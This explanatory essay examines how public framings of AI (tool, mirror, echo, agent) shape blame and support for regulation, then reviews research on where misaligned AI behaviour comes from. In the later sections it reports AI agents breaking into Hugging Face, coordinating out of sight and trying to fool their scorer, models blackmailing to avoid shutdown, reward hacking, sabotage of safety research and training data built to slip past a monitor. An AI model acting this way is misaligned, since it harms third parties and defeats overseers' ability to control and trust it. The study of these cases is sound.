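Interviews best show how people's view of a problem's cause leads them to a remedy. For *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues interviewed 25 Americans for two hours each about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The study was for the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises campaigners on how to present social issues.

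Many participants saw technology as a tool and compared phones and computers to hammers or spoons. They assumed that tools are objective and that their makers mean well, so they blamed any harm on "bad actors" who misuse them. They wanted experts to train users and the government to watch for companies that use AI unethically. They expected technology companies to make sure their own products worked properly.

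The same people also expressed an idea closer to the mirror framing. They talked about data that somebody had "fed" into AI and answers that it "spits out", as in the slogan "garbage in, garbage out", and concluded that the data needs to be accurate. But accurate data can also do harm. Even if a police force records every arrest correctly, an algorithm trained on those records will still send more officers to the neighbourhoods that the force already watches most closely. Somebody who thinks that output reflects input may therefore ask for an accuracy check that would not detect this problem.

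Some participants thought of AI as a fortune teller that could predict crime, abuse or disease. One suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could watch them around the clock. Participants knew that AI makes mistakes, including fatal ones, but they called these "glitches". That word implies that a repair is enough, but biased arrest records may be a reason not to use the system at all.

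Twenty-five interviews can show which ideas people connect, but not how common those connections are. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few people had talked to a language model.

### Who gets the blame

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested whether wording alone can shift blame. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. One version describes Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error", while the other describes it as an instrument, designed by a company, that generated the dangerous recommendation. The 122 students who finished the study and remembered the story then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

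Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when they read the agent version. More experienced students did not, and if anything held it less responsible. According to the researchers, people who have no mental model of AI adopt the one a text suggests, while people who already have one keep it.

The evidence for this is weak. The AI's average rating was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, and the effect appears only in a statistical model that takes experience into account. The paper also reports that the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72.1 against 69.3). The researchers warn that averages summarize these ratings poorly because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. Hou and colleagues, who had a much larger sample, found evidence against an effect of humanlike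 wording on responsibility.

Experience mattered more than wording in how much students blamed the AI. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average blame rating of 60, compared with 34 for the quarter with the most. Overall, students blamed the company most (71), then the AI (49) and the patients (42).

How people assign blame depends far more on what an AI does in a story than on the story's grammar. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts, and varied who made which decisions. About 54 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

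| Who decides | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

In the top row, the AI is little more than a tool, and people mostly blame the user. Once the AI chooses the means, they mostly blame the AI. They blame it no more when it also sets the goal, even though it then seeks money to gain influence over society. People may therefore see a goal the AI sets itself as no worse than a harmful shortcut to a goal somebody gave it. But the two call for different precautions. Better bank security might be enough to stop the shortcut, while an AI seeking influence could try something else, such as persuading large numbers of people.

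Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. People seem to assume that a human could have refused.

In a further experiment, the story included a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the theft. They judged the user less harshly than people who had read the story without a developer did, but rated the AI about the same. People can apparently blame the machine heavily and its maker as well, at least when they read that the maker was negligent. This bears on the worry that describing AI as an agent lets companies escape responsibility.

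Neither study asked participants which safety measures they wanted. The stories also stated who had made each decision, which people with different views of AI disagree about in real cases. Someone who believes AI is a mirror might say that the AI didn't choose to hack but copied the criminals in its training data. How such a person would divide the blame remains untested.

### Testing the word "echo"

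The closest test of a mirror framing is the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which uses the word "echo." An echo, like a reflection, gives back something that came from elsewhere. The institute had found that people instead regard AI either as an objective tool or as a force opposed to humankind, and it chose the word to make them think about biased data and the humans behind the system.

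The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. They also held 100 short interviews and six focus groups totaling 36 people. Each survey participant either read one short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. The researchers compared each message's readers with the people who read no message.

The third survey included the echo message, which explained that AI finds patterns in data, lacks consciousness and depends on humans at every stage. It added that society is biased and that "these biases are often echoed in AI results." A second version instead described a society in which a few people have most of the control and claimed that "AI echoes the interests of people in positions of power."

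The table shows the results that the FrameWorks Institute published as percentage changes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (5% level), and a plus sign marks a marginal one (10% level). Each of the last three rows covers two versions of a message.

| Message | Belief | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| Echo and power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50%* |
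| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −3.99%* |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57%+ |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" | AI is unbiased | −2.99% and −3.23% |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.75% to +7.24% |
| Human involvement | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |

The "garbage in" messages warned that AI is only as good as its data, and one added that people also interpret the AI's results with their own biases. Two of the six results for these messages were significant and two were marginal. The human involvement messages described the people who choose data, design systems and use the systems' results. Of the two results for these messages, one was significant and the other marginal.

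These changes are all in the direction the institute wanted, but small. The echo alone had no clear effect. Adding power seems to have helped, although the published results compare each version only with people who read nothing. If the third survey's 15 groups were equal in size, each had only about 225 people, so the difference between the two versions is uncertain.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the rest of the message. Both versions stated that AI lacks consciousness and needs humans, and either statement could have changed readers' answers. One of the amplifier messages was almost identical to the echo message, with "amplified" in place of "echoed", so comparing the two would show the effect of the word itself. But the institute published results on different beliefs for each metaphor, so they can't be compared.

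Chance may also explain some of the results. The three surveys tested 32 messages and asked five sets of questions. If the researchers compared every message with the control group on every set, they made 160 comparisons, of which about eight would be significant by chance alone. The appendix contains only the results that support the institute's recommendations.

Some questions also closely resembled the messages. One asked whether AI generates text, images and videos that "replicate the existing bias in our society", which is more or less what the echo message had just told people. Agreement shows that they accepted the point, or at least remembered it, but not that they would apply it to a new case.

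### From an echo to a policy

Participants also rated a list of policies, most of which were about data or the duties of companies. In the second and third surveys, they could support a right to sue over harm, limits on the personal data that companies may hold, yearly checks for bias, independent audits of training data and a federal commission to regulate AI. The questions suit somebody with the mirror framing well. None of them asked about shutting down an AI system, containing it or limiting what it may do without approval. (The first survey did ask about halting AI until an independent ethical assessment was complete, but the echo messages were not part of that survey.)

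The published graphs don't include results on policy support, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether the echo message made people want more audits. The survey could not have shown whether the message made them less interested in an off switch.

In its August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, the FrameWorks Institute tells campaigners that talking about power increases support for regulation. But the published evidence for this comes from interviews, in which people who had read messages about power proposed remedies such as open data and stricter rules for the industry. Those messages had already called for holding companies accountable and giving people rights over their data, so some participants may only have been repeating them.

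The interviews about the amplifier are more informative because that message suggested no remedy. Participants proposed more government regulation, better training for programmers, media lessons for users and notices on AI that relies on biased information. These measures address people and data, as one would expect from the mirror framing. However, the message was entirely about bias in data, so participants had little reason to think of anything else.

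### Calming the fear of a takeover

Some people in the focus groups began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The researchers then showed them a definition stating that AI has no awareness or consciousness. According to the FrameWorks Institute, this seemed to reassure them, and the conversation turned to what humans could do with the technology. The institute considers this a success and recommends the definition partly because it pushes "existential fears" into the background.

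The institute also warns that people who hear that AI has no mind may conclude that its answers are objective and free of error, which resembles the machine heuristic. It therefore advises campaigners to explain in the same message that humans are involved throughout and that data can be biased.

There is a good case for this kind of reassurance. Somebody who fears that a computer will become conscious and resent its owners probably misunderstands how AI works, and a plain description may correct that. People who think AI is unstoppable also have little reason to support a law about it. The institute is mostly concerned with systems that score people for police forces, insurers and welfare agencies. An algorithm that calculates a child's risk of going into foster care may contribute to separating a disabled parent from a child, even though it is not going to take over anything.

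But the definition does not justify this much reassurance. A system can have a goal without being aware, as the chess program does, so learning that AI lacks consciousness should not change anyone's estimate of whether it might pursue a harmful goal. To judge that, people would need to know how developers train and test AI systems and what the systems can do. The definition mentions only patterns in data and omits the rewards used in training.

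In its toolkit, the FrameWorks Institute tells campaigners not to describe AI as having "its own intentions, motivations, or agency." This is sensible advice for a foster care algorithm, but when a system plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, campaigners who follow it would avoid the description most likely to make people ask what the system is trying to do.

The definition probably corrected a mistake about consciousness, but it may also have weakened some people's concern about control without good reason. The institute did not report these effects separately. A better test would ask people how likely AI is to become conscious and how likely it is to do harm while pursuing an aim nobody gave it. If the definition lowered both answers, it would be doing more than correcting the mistake about consciousness.

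The institute's aims help explain why it saw no problem. It wants AI to advance social justice, addresses its toolkit to "progressive movements", and partnered with the MacArthur Foundation on the earlier interviews. For an organisation with these aims, moving the conversation from killer robots to racial bias is an improvement. That does not make its findings wrong, and groups that campaign about human extinction have the opposite incentive.

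The institute also assumes that fearing one risk makes people worry less about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. The headlines raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. They did not consistently make participants less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, people who had read the headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did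 not recur in the next experiment.

People can therefore worry about both present harms and extinction. But time for conversation and parliamentary debate is limited, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. Campaigners may not have to choose between the two, because in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a message that moved from present problems to a model escaping its test environment appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

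### Perceived risk and support for regulation

If a framing changes how much danger people see in AI, it could also change which laws they support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined the link between perceived risk and support for regulation, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm people in the United States. It also asked about slowing AI development and about banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

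Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both kinds of policy. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale) scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and almost one point higher on support for bans, even after controlling for demographics and trust. Demographics alone explained only 6 to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%.

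Trust had smaller effects. People who trusted AI systems more were less supportive of slowing AI or banning advanced versions of it, so a framing that lowers trust might slightly raise support for such measures. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI but no less supportive of bans. People who trusted government more were more supportive of both, but two of the three questions used to measure this trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who think regulation would work have more reason to want it.

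Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They also found that people who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. They did not confirm the role of trust, since neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government made a significant difference. The two surveys' results may differ because the questions were different. A person who trusts OpenAI or Google can accept that AI needs some rules and still oppose a ban.

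Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would be in charge and whether they would be national or international. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, and the preference was stronger among those who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable. People who see AI as a mirror might find it fairly predictable, since a mirror only shows what is in front of it, and might therefore care less about safety. But the survey asked about effects on society, which could be unpredictable even if the technology were not.

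Political views made no difference to these choices. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used 2023 data from Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment.

Knowledge of AI seems to increase support for regulation, but experience with it may not. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Americans who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to want strong regulation. Frequent users and people who called themselves experts held views closer to those of people who knew little. The more experienced students in the Dr. A.I. study also blamed the AI less. Familiarity may make AI feel like an ordinary tool without teaching people much about it.

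All of this evidence is correlational. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, but people who already want one may rate the risks higher to justify it. None of these surveys measured whether respondents saw AI as a mirror, and that belief could raise or lower perceived risk. Someone who thinks AI echoes a racist society may see it as very harmful and want to slow it down, while someone who thinks it only repeats what users say may see little to regulate.

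Broad poll questions also don't show which safeguards people want. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for required safeguards, found that American voters preferred them to both a ban and no regulation. One supporter may be thinking of audits for biased hiring software and another of a way to shut down a system that ignores instructions. A law that required only audits would not address the second supporter's concern.

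## Where the behaviour of AI models comes from

According to research on AI models, much of their behaviour comes from their training data. But unwanted aims have at least two other sources, so auditing that data is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. The belief that AI is a mirror explains these other sources poorly.

### Three sources of unwanted aims

Suppose a phone company asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate software by itself, to resolve 500 customer complaints by Friday. On Thursday, a manager finds that the agent has closed 200 complaints without answering them and has tried to log in with a supervisor's password.

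The agent may have been imitating people, since its training text probably includes call-centre workers' boasts about closing complaints unread. The view that AI "only reflects us" explains this well and usefully predicts that a model trained on different text would behave differently.

Alternatively, training may have rewarded the model for closing complaints without answering them. If a program counted closed complaints during training and nobody checked the replies, closing a complaint unanswered scored as well as answering it and took less work. Researchers call this kind of unintended shortcut to a high score reward hacking. The people who wrote the faulty scoring rule are responsible for the result, even though they neither wanted the habit nor behaved that way themselves. A model could acquire it even if every call-centre worker in its training text were conscientious. Changing the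 scoring might remove the habit, but cleaning up the text would not.

The attempt to log in may have a third source, a sub-goal that the agent adopted to finish its task. If the software lets only supervisors close old complaints, the password is useful to anyone who has to close them. If this is the source, the agent should stop trying to log in once the manager gives it permission to close the complaints. The belief that AI only reflects us does not predict this change, because the training text and the request stay the same.

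The same behaviour could come from more than one source. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The models may have been imitating science fiction, which contains many machines that resist shutdown. They may also have resisted because staying switched on is useful for finishing almost any task. To tell the sources apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

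### Text about misbehaving AI

The best evidence that AI mirrors its training text comes from an experiment that changed only the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

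The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The bad option always offered some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios.

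| What the model learned from | Bad option chosen (situations in the documents) | Bad option chosen (other situations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What the model read about AI clearly affected its choices. However, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding stories about bad AI moved it only slightly closer to 50%, and made no difference in situations the stories did not cover. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of good examples more clearly than the harm of bad ones. The best evidence of harm is that filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%.

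Tice and colleagues next put all four models through the same further training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now chose the bad option less often than the ordinary-text model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to target. If so, adding stories about bad AI to a model's training text can lead to better behaviour, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were a mirror.

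Language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, so the two models that learned from them were partly reflecting other models rather than people. None of the four models had to carry out tasks that it could win by cheating, so the experiment cannot show how much rewards or obstacles matter.

Fiction can also affect behaviour when it looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The data had to pass an automated monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against it. After enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. This supports the idea that models pick up conduct from stories,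 and shows that audits of training data can miss harmful examples.

The effect of fiction is hard to measure, though. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a model trained on fiction may answer in the style of a story, and an automated judge may mark that style as misaligned. Answering a request for advice in the style of a novel is a fault, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has acquired a villain's aims.

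### Playing a villain

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. In one study, the bad training data was only a small amount of computer code.

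Evans thinks such a model is most likely playing a role. Flawed code contains nothing about Hitler, so the model must have learned what a villain says from its earlier training data. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise suggests that the later training brings out a character the model had already learned. This is good evidence for the view that AI is a mirror.

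However, the effect is often small. In that paper, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 2% to 5% of the time, while the original model never did. Models trained on "educational" examples did no better, at 4.5% to 8%, though the margins of error are wide and the two groups may not differ. In earlier research, "educational" meant that the user had an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class. If models become misaligned because they infer bad intentions from the code, an innocent reason should make misaligned answers less common.

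Emergent misalignment can also depend on irrelevant details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. The cure depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. Because a model can drop the misaligned role so easily, the role is weak evidence of a lasting aim.

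### Habits that rewards strengthen

A program can learn to cheat without reading any human text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, about a decade ago, the company trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Its makers had wanted it to race, and its behaviour reflected them only in that they had decided what earned points.

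Language models are harder to interpret because their training text includes accounts of cheating. But they are trained on most of that text before the rewards begin, so a habit that grows during reward training needs a further explanation. In 2026, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs for such habits. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the testing system to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one training run.

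These findings fit reward hacking better than imitation, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. OpenAI looked for the behaviour after it had caused problems and published no results from an otherwise identical run without the flawed tasks.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which learning to cheat on coding tasks made a model misaligned more broadly. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it would try to sabotage the work. Evans discusses the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

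Rewards strengthened the model's cheating, and imitation of human writing may have led it to misbehave in other ways, since people who cheat in stories and court reports are often dishonest about other things too. If so, the idea that AI is a mirror explains why the misbehaviour spread but not why it began. Removing villains from the training text might limit the spread, but the model would still have learned to cheat.

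### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day.

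Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages for others in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. By 12 July, they had gained extensive access to Hugging Face's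 systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, although one of its teams had noticed message board activity in late May.

The agents had little need of the flags, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Much of their later work went into fooling this check, and they searched Hugging Face for clues. METR judged that they seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. For about 30, the main motive was finding solutions or other agents' records.

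They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

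These findings about motives are uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect.

Imitation explains part of what happened. The agents wrote about "permadeath", a term from video games, and people have long cheated on tests in groups. But most of the agents were copies of a single model, trained on the same text, so that text cannot explain why some tasks led to the message board and others did not. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to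 be discussed there as any other. Obstacles evidently mattered a great deal, as they would if the agents were adopting sub-goals.

Rewards seem to have mattered too. OpenAI trained its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes this training led some agents to contact others without permission, and that rewards then strengthened the habit. During one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent.

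### A by-product or a goal of its own?

OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, gave a similar explanation, saying that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information became useful for that. If this is right, the agents were pursuing an assigned goal in a terrible way and had no goal that originated with the models in any strong sense.

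One way to check whether an aim was a sub-goal is to see whether the agent gave it up when it stopped being useful for the task. An agent that coordinated many of the others was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test programs. When the agents it sent found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In later tests, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into systems when they had the instructions and software used in its public products.

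Agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain as a by-product. Some set alarms that would go off when the scorer ran and post details about it to the message board. An agent could gain nothing from its own alarm, because it would have stopped running by then, and a malfunction might make the agent fail. One of these agents described the act as altruistic. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. The agents were not entirely selfless, since several thought they had already spoiled their own scores, and the agent that invented the alarms removed its own because the risk was too high.

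The agents in the incident therefore had several aims, some more plausibly their own than others. The break-in was mostly a step towards other goals. Tricking the scorer was closer to an aim of their own, because the instructions said that only the specified weakness counted. Nobody had asked the agents to look successful, but training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Helping the group is the most plausible example of an aim of their own, since it could conflict with an agent's own task. Even so, the agents may have been overapplying a habit learned in teamwork training, or obeying other agents' requests. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

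Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not the attack was a by-product, so that label should not reassure anyone. The distinction matters more for prevention. To address imitation, OpenAI says it is adding more examples of safe conduct to the text its models first learn from. It is also changing its rewards to discourage cheating and to teach agents to stop when a task is broken, so that they are less likely to look for a way around an obstacle. An audit of the training text would have covered only the imitation problem.

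### New ideas and new goals

In 2026, AI systems found proofs for problems that mathematicians had not solved, and proof-checking software confirmed some of them. The models could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had found them before. This is strong evidence against the belief that AI can produce nothing new, which leads some people to call it a mirror.

Even if such proofs only recombine ideas from human mathematics, people's original work may also grow out of what they were taught, as Turing pointed out. If a system that produces these proofs still counts as a mirror, then calling AI a mirror doesn't rule out anything it might do.

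The proofs do not show, however, that the models have aims. A system can find an original answer to a question that somebody else chose, and it may have no interest in the question afterwards. The phone company's agent did something unoriginal, since closing complaints unread is an old trick in customer service. But if faulty rewards taught the agent to do this, the trick serves an aim that nobody gave it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the proofs that AI must want things, or to think that AI can't have aims because it only repeats old ideas.

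Originality makes unwanted aims more dangerous. In July, the agents discovered previously unknown security flaws, so defences against familiar tricks were not enough. Some of their other ideas were less original. Two agents separately thought of setting up personal mailboxes, which people have used for centuries, on the message board.

### Models as cultural technologies

The most developed academic case against seeing AI models as agents is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which argues that large models are best understood as technologies comparable to libraries and markets. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, although it leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

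On this view, people see an agent in a chatbot for the same reason they see one in Peter Rabbit. Stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and the chatbot is the latest. Real agents act on a changing world, form ideas about it, revise those ideas as evidence comes in and devise new goals. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that machines might one day do this but thought that all existing systems were very far from it. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay that builds on their work, still calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

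Unlike the everyday mirror belief, this position is a warning, as is Vallor's argument. Farrell and colleagues think that comparing models to print or markets makes the models' likely effects look larger, and they point out that technologies without aims have done great harm. Before 2008, for example, central banks judged the economy by a few key statistics and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

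The position also explains imitation well. A model that has absorbed stories about treacherous machines and plays one when prompted is transmitting culture. The position explains reward training less well. Farrell and colleagues discuss it mainly as people rating answers, which also passes on human judgement. But when a program scores the system, as in the boat race, the system can learn behaviour that no person has judged or approved.

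The July incident is a further difficulty because the agents did several things that were supposed to set real agents apart. They acted on the outside world. When their computers kept restarting without warning, they first suspected a lack of memory, dropped that explanation after other agents reported counterexamples, and set up an automatic log to test new explanations. They also made confident but wrong predictions about the restarts. Whether they devised new goals is less clear, for the reasons already given.

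Farrell and colleagues could reply that the language model is still a cultural technology, and that it behaved like an agent only because OpenAI connected it to tools and left it running for days. That description may be right. But companies increasingly sell models in this form, so anyone judging the risks has to consider the whole system.

Their own comparison also allows for unwanted aims. If a government rewards a hospital for seeing emergency patients within four hours, the hospital may keep patients waiting in ambulances so that the clock starts later. This can happen without any of the staff wanting it, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that the hospital has a mind. Anyone predicting what the hospital will do next should consider what it is rewarded for as well as the people who work there.

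## How people respond to evidence that a model pursues its own goals

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which language models blackmailed an executive at a fictional company. Each model handled the company's email, and some had instructions to pursue a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that the executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also did so in most runs.

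The result looks like strong evidence for the agent framing because nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. People with other framings can also explain it, and some of their explanations are good, but it is hard to tell these from explanations that would have fitted any result.

### Explaining the blackmail

Someone who sees AI as a mirror can say that Claude was copying science fiction when it resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is reasonable, given the results of Tice and colleagues, and it predicts that models trained without stories of rebellious machines will resort to blackmail less often. Without such a prediction, the explanation would fit either outcome, and a result supports an explanation only if it was more likely under that explanation than under others. Fiction also contains loyal robots, so if Claude had accepted the shutdown, the same person could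 have said that it was copying one of those.

A believer in the mirror can also say that the researchers staged the blackmail, so the models only reflected the scenario they were given. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The 96% figure therefore does not estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone. But the staging does not fully explain the results. When the researchers kept the affair but removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict over goals, most models rarely or never blackmailed the executive. Claude Opus 4 also used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A model that was only playing a part for the researchers would probably use blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested,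 although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behavior.

People can also answer that the company built the model that way. This answer is useful when it identifies a decision the company could change. For example, OpenAI traced its agents' unauthorised contact with each other to training in delegation.

People who see AI as a tool will look for a malfunction or misuse. Malfunction doesn't fit well, because it usually stops a device from doing its job, whereas these models found a secret, worked out who could cancel the shutdown and wrote that person a threatening email. Misuse fits the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face somewhat better, because the agents were far less likely to break into systems under the conditions of OpenAI's public products, but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

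Someone who sees AI as an oracle will interpret such behaviour as an error. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about how OpenAI scored their test, but ignorance doesn't fully explain what they did. Many of them recognised that the attack lay outside their task. Models in the blackmail tests also often wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead.

People who see AI as an agent can accept a model's blackmail in a test as a sign of intent, sometimes too quickly. They may see a will to survive in a model that was protecting the goal its instructions had set. If a newer model passes the same test, they can say that it recognised the test and hid its aims. That is a real possibility, but if blackmail and good behaviour both count as evidence of hidden aims, no result could count as evidence against them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared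 research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, and warned against relying on anecdotes and attributing human traits too readily.

The break-in should trouble anyone who dismissed the blackmail tests as staged, because Hugging Face is a real company and no researcher scripted the attack. They can still say that the agents copied human hackers or that OpenAI was careless, and either explanation may be partly right. But switching explanations is a warning sign if they never say what a model would have to do to change their mind.

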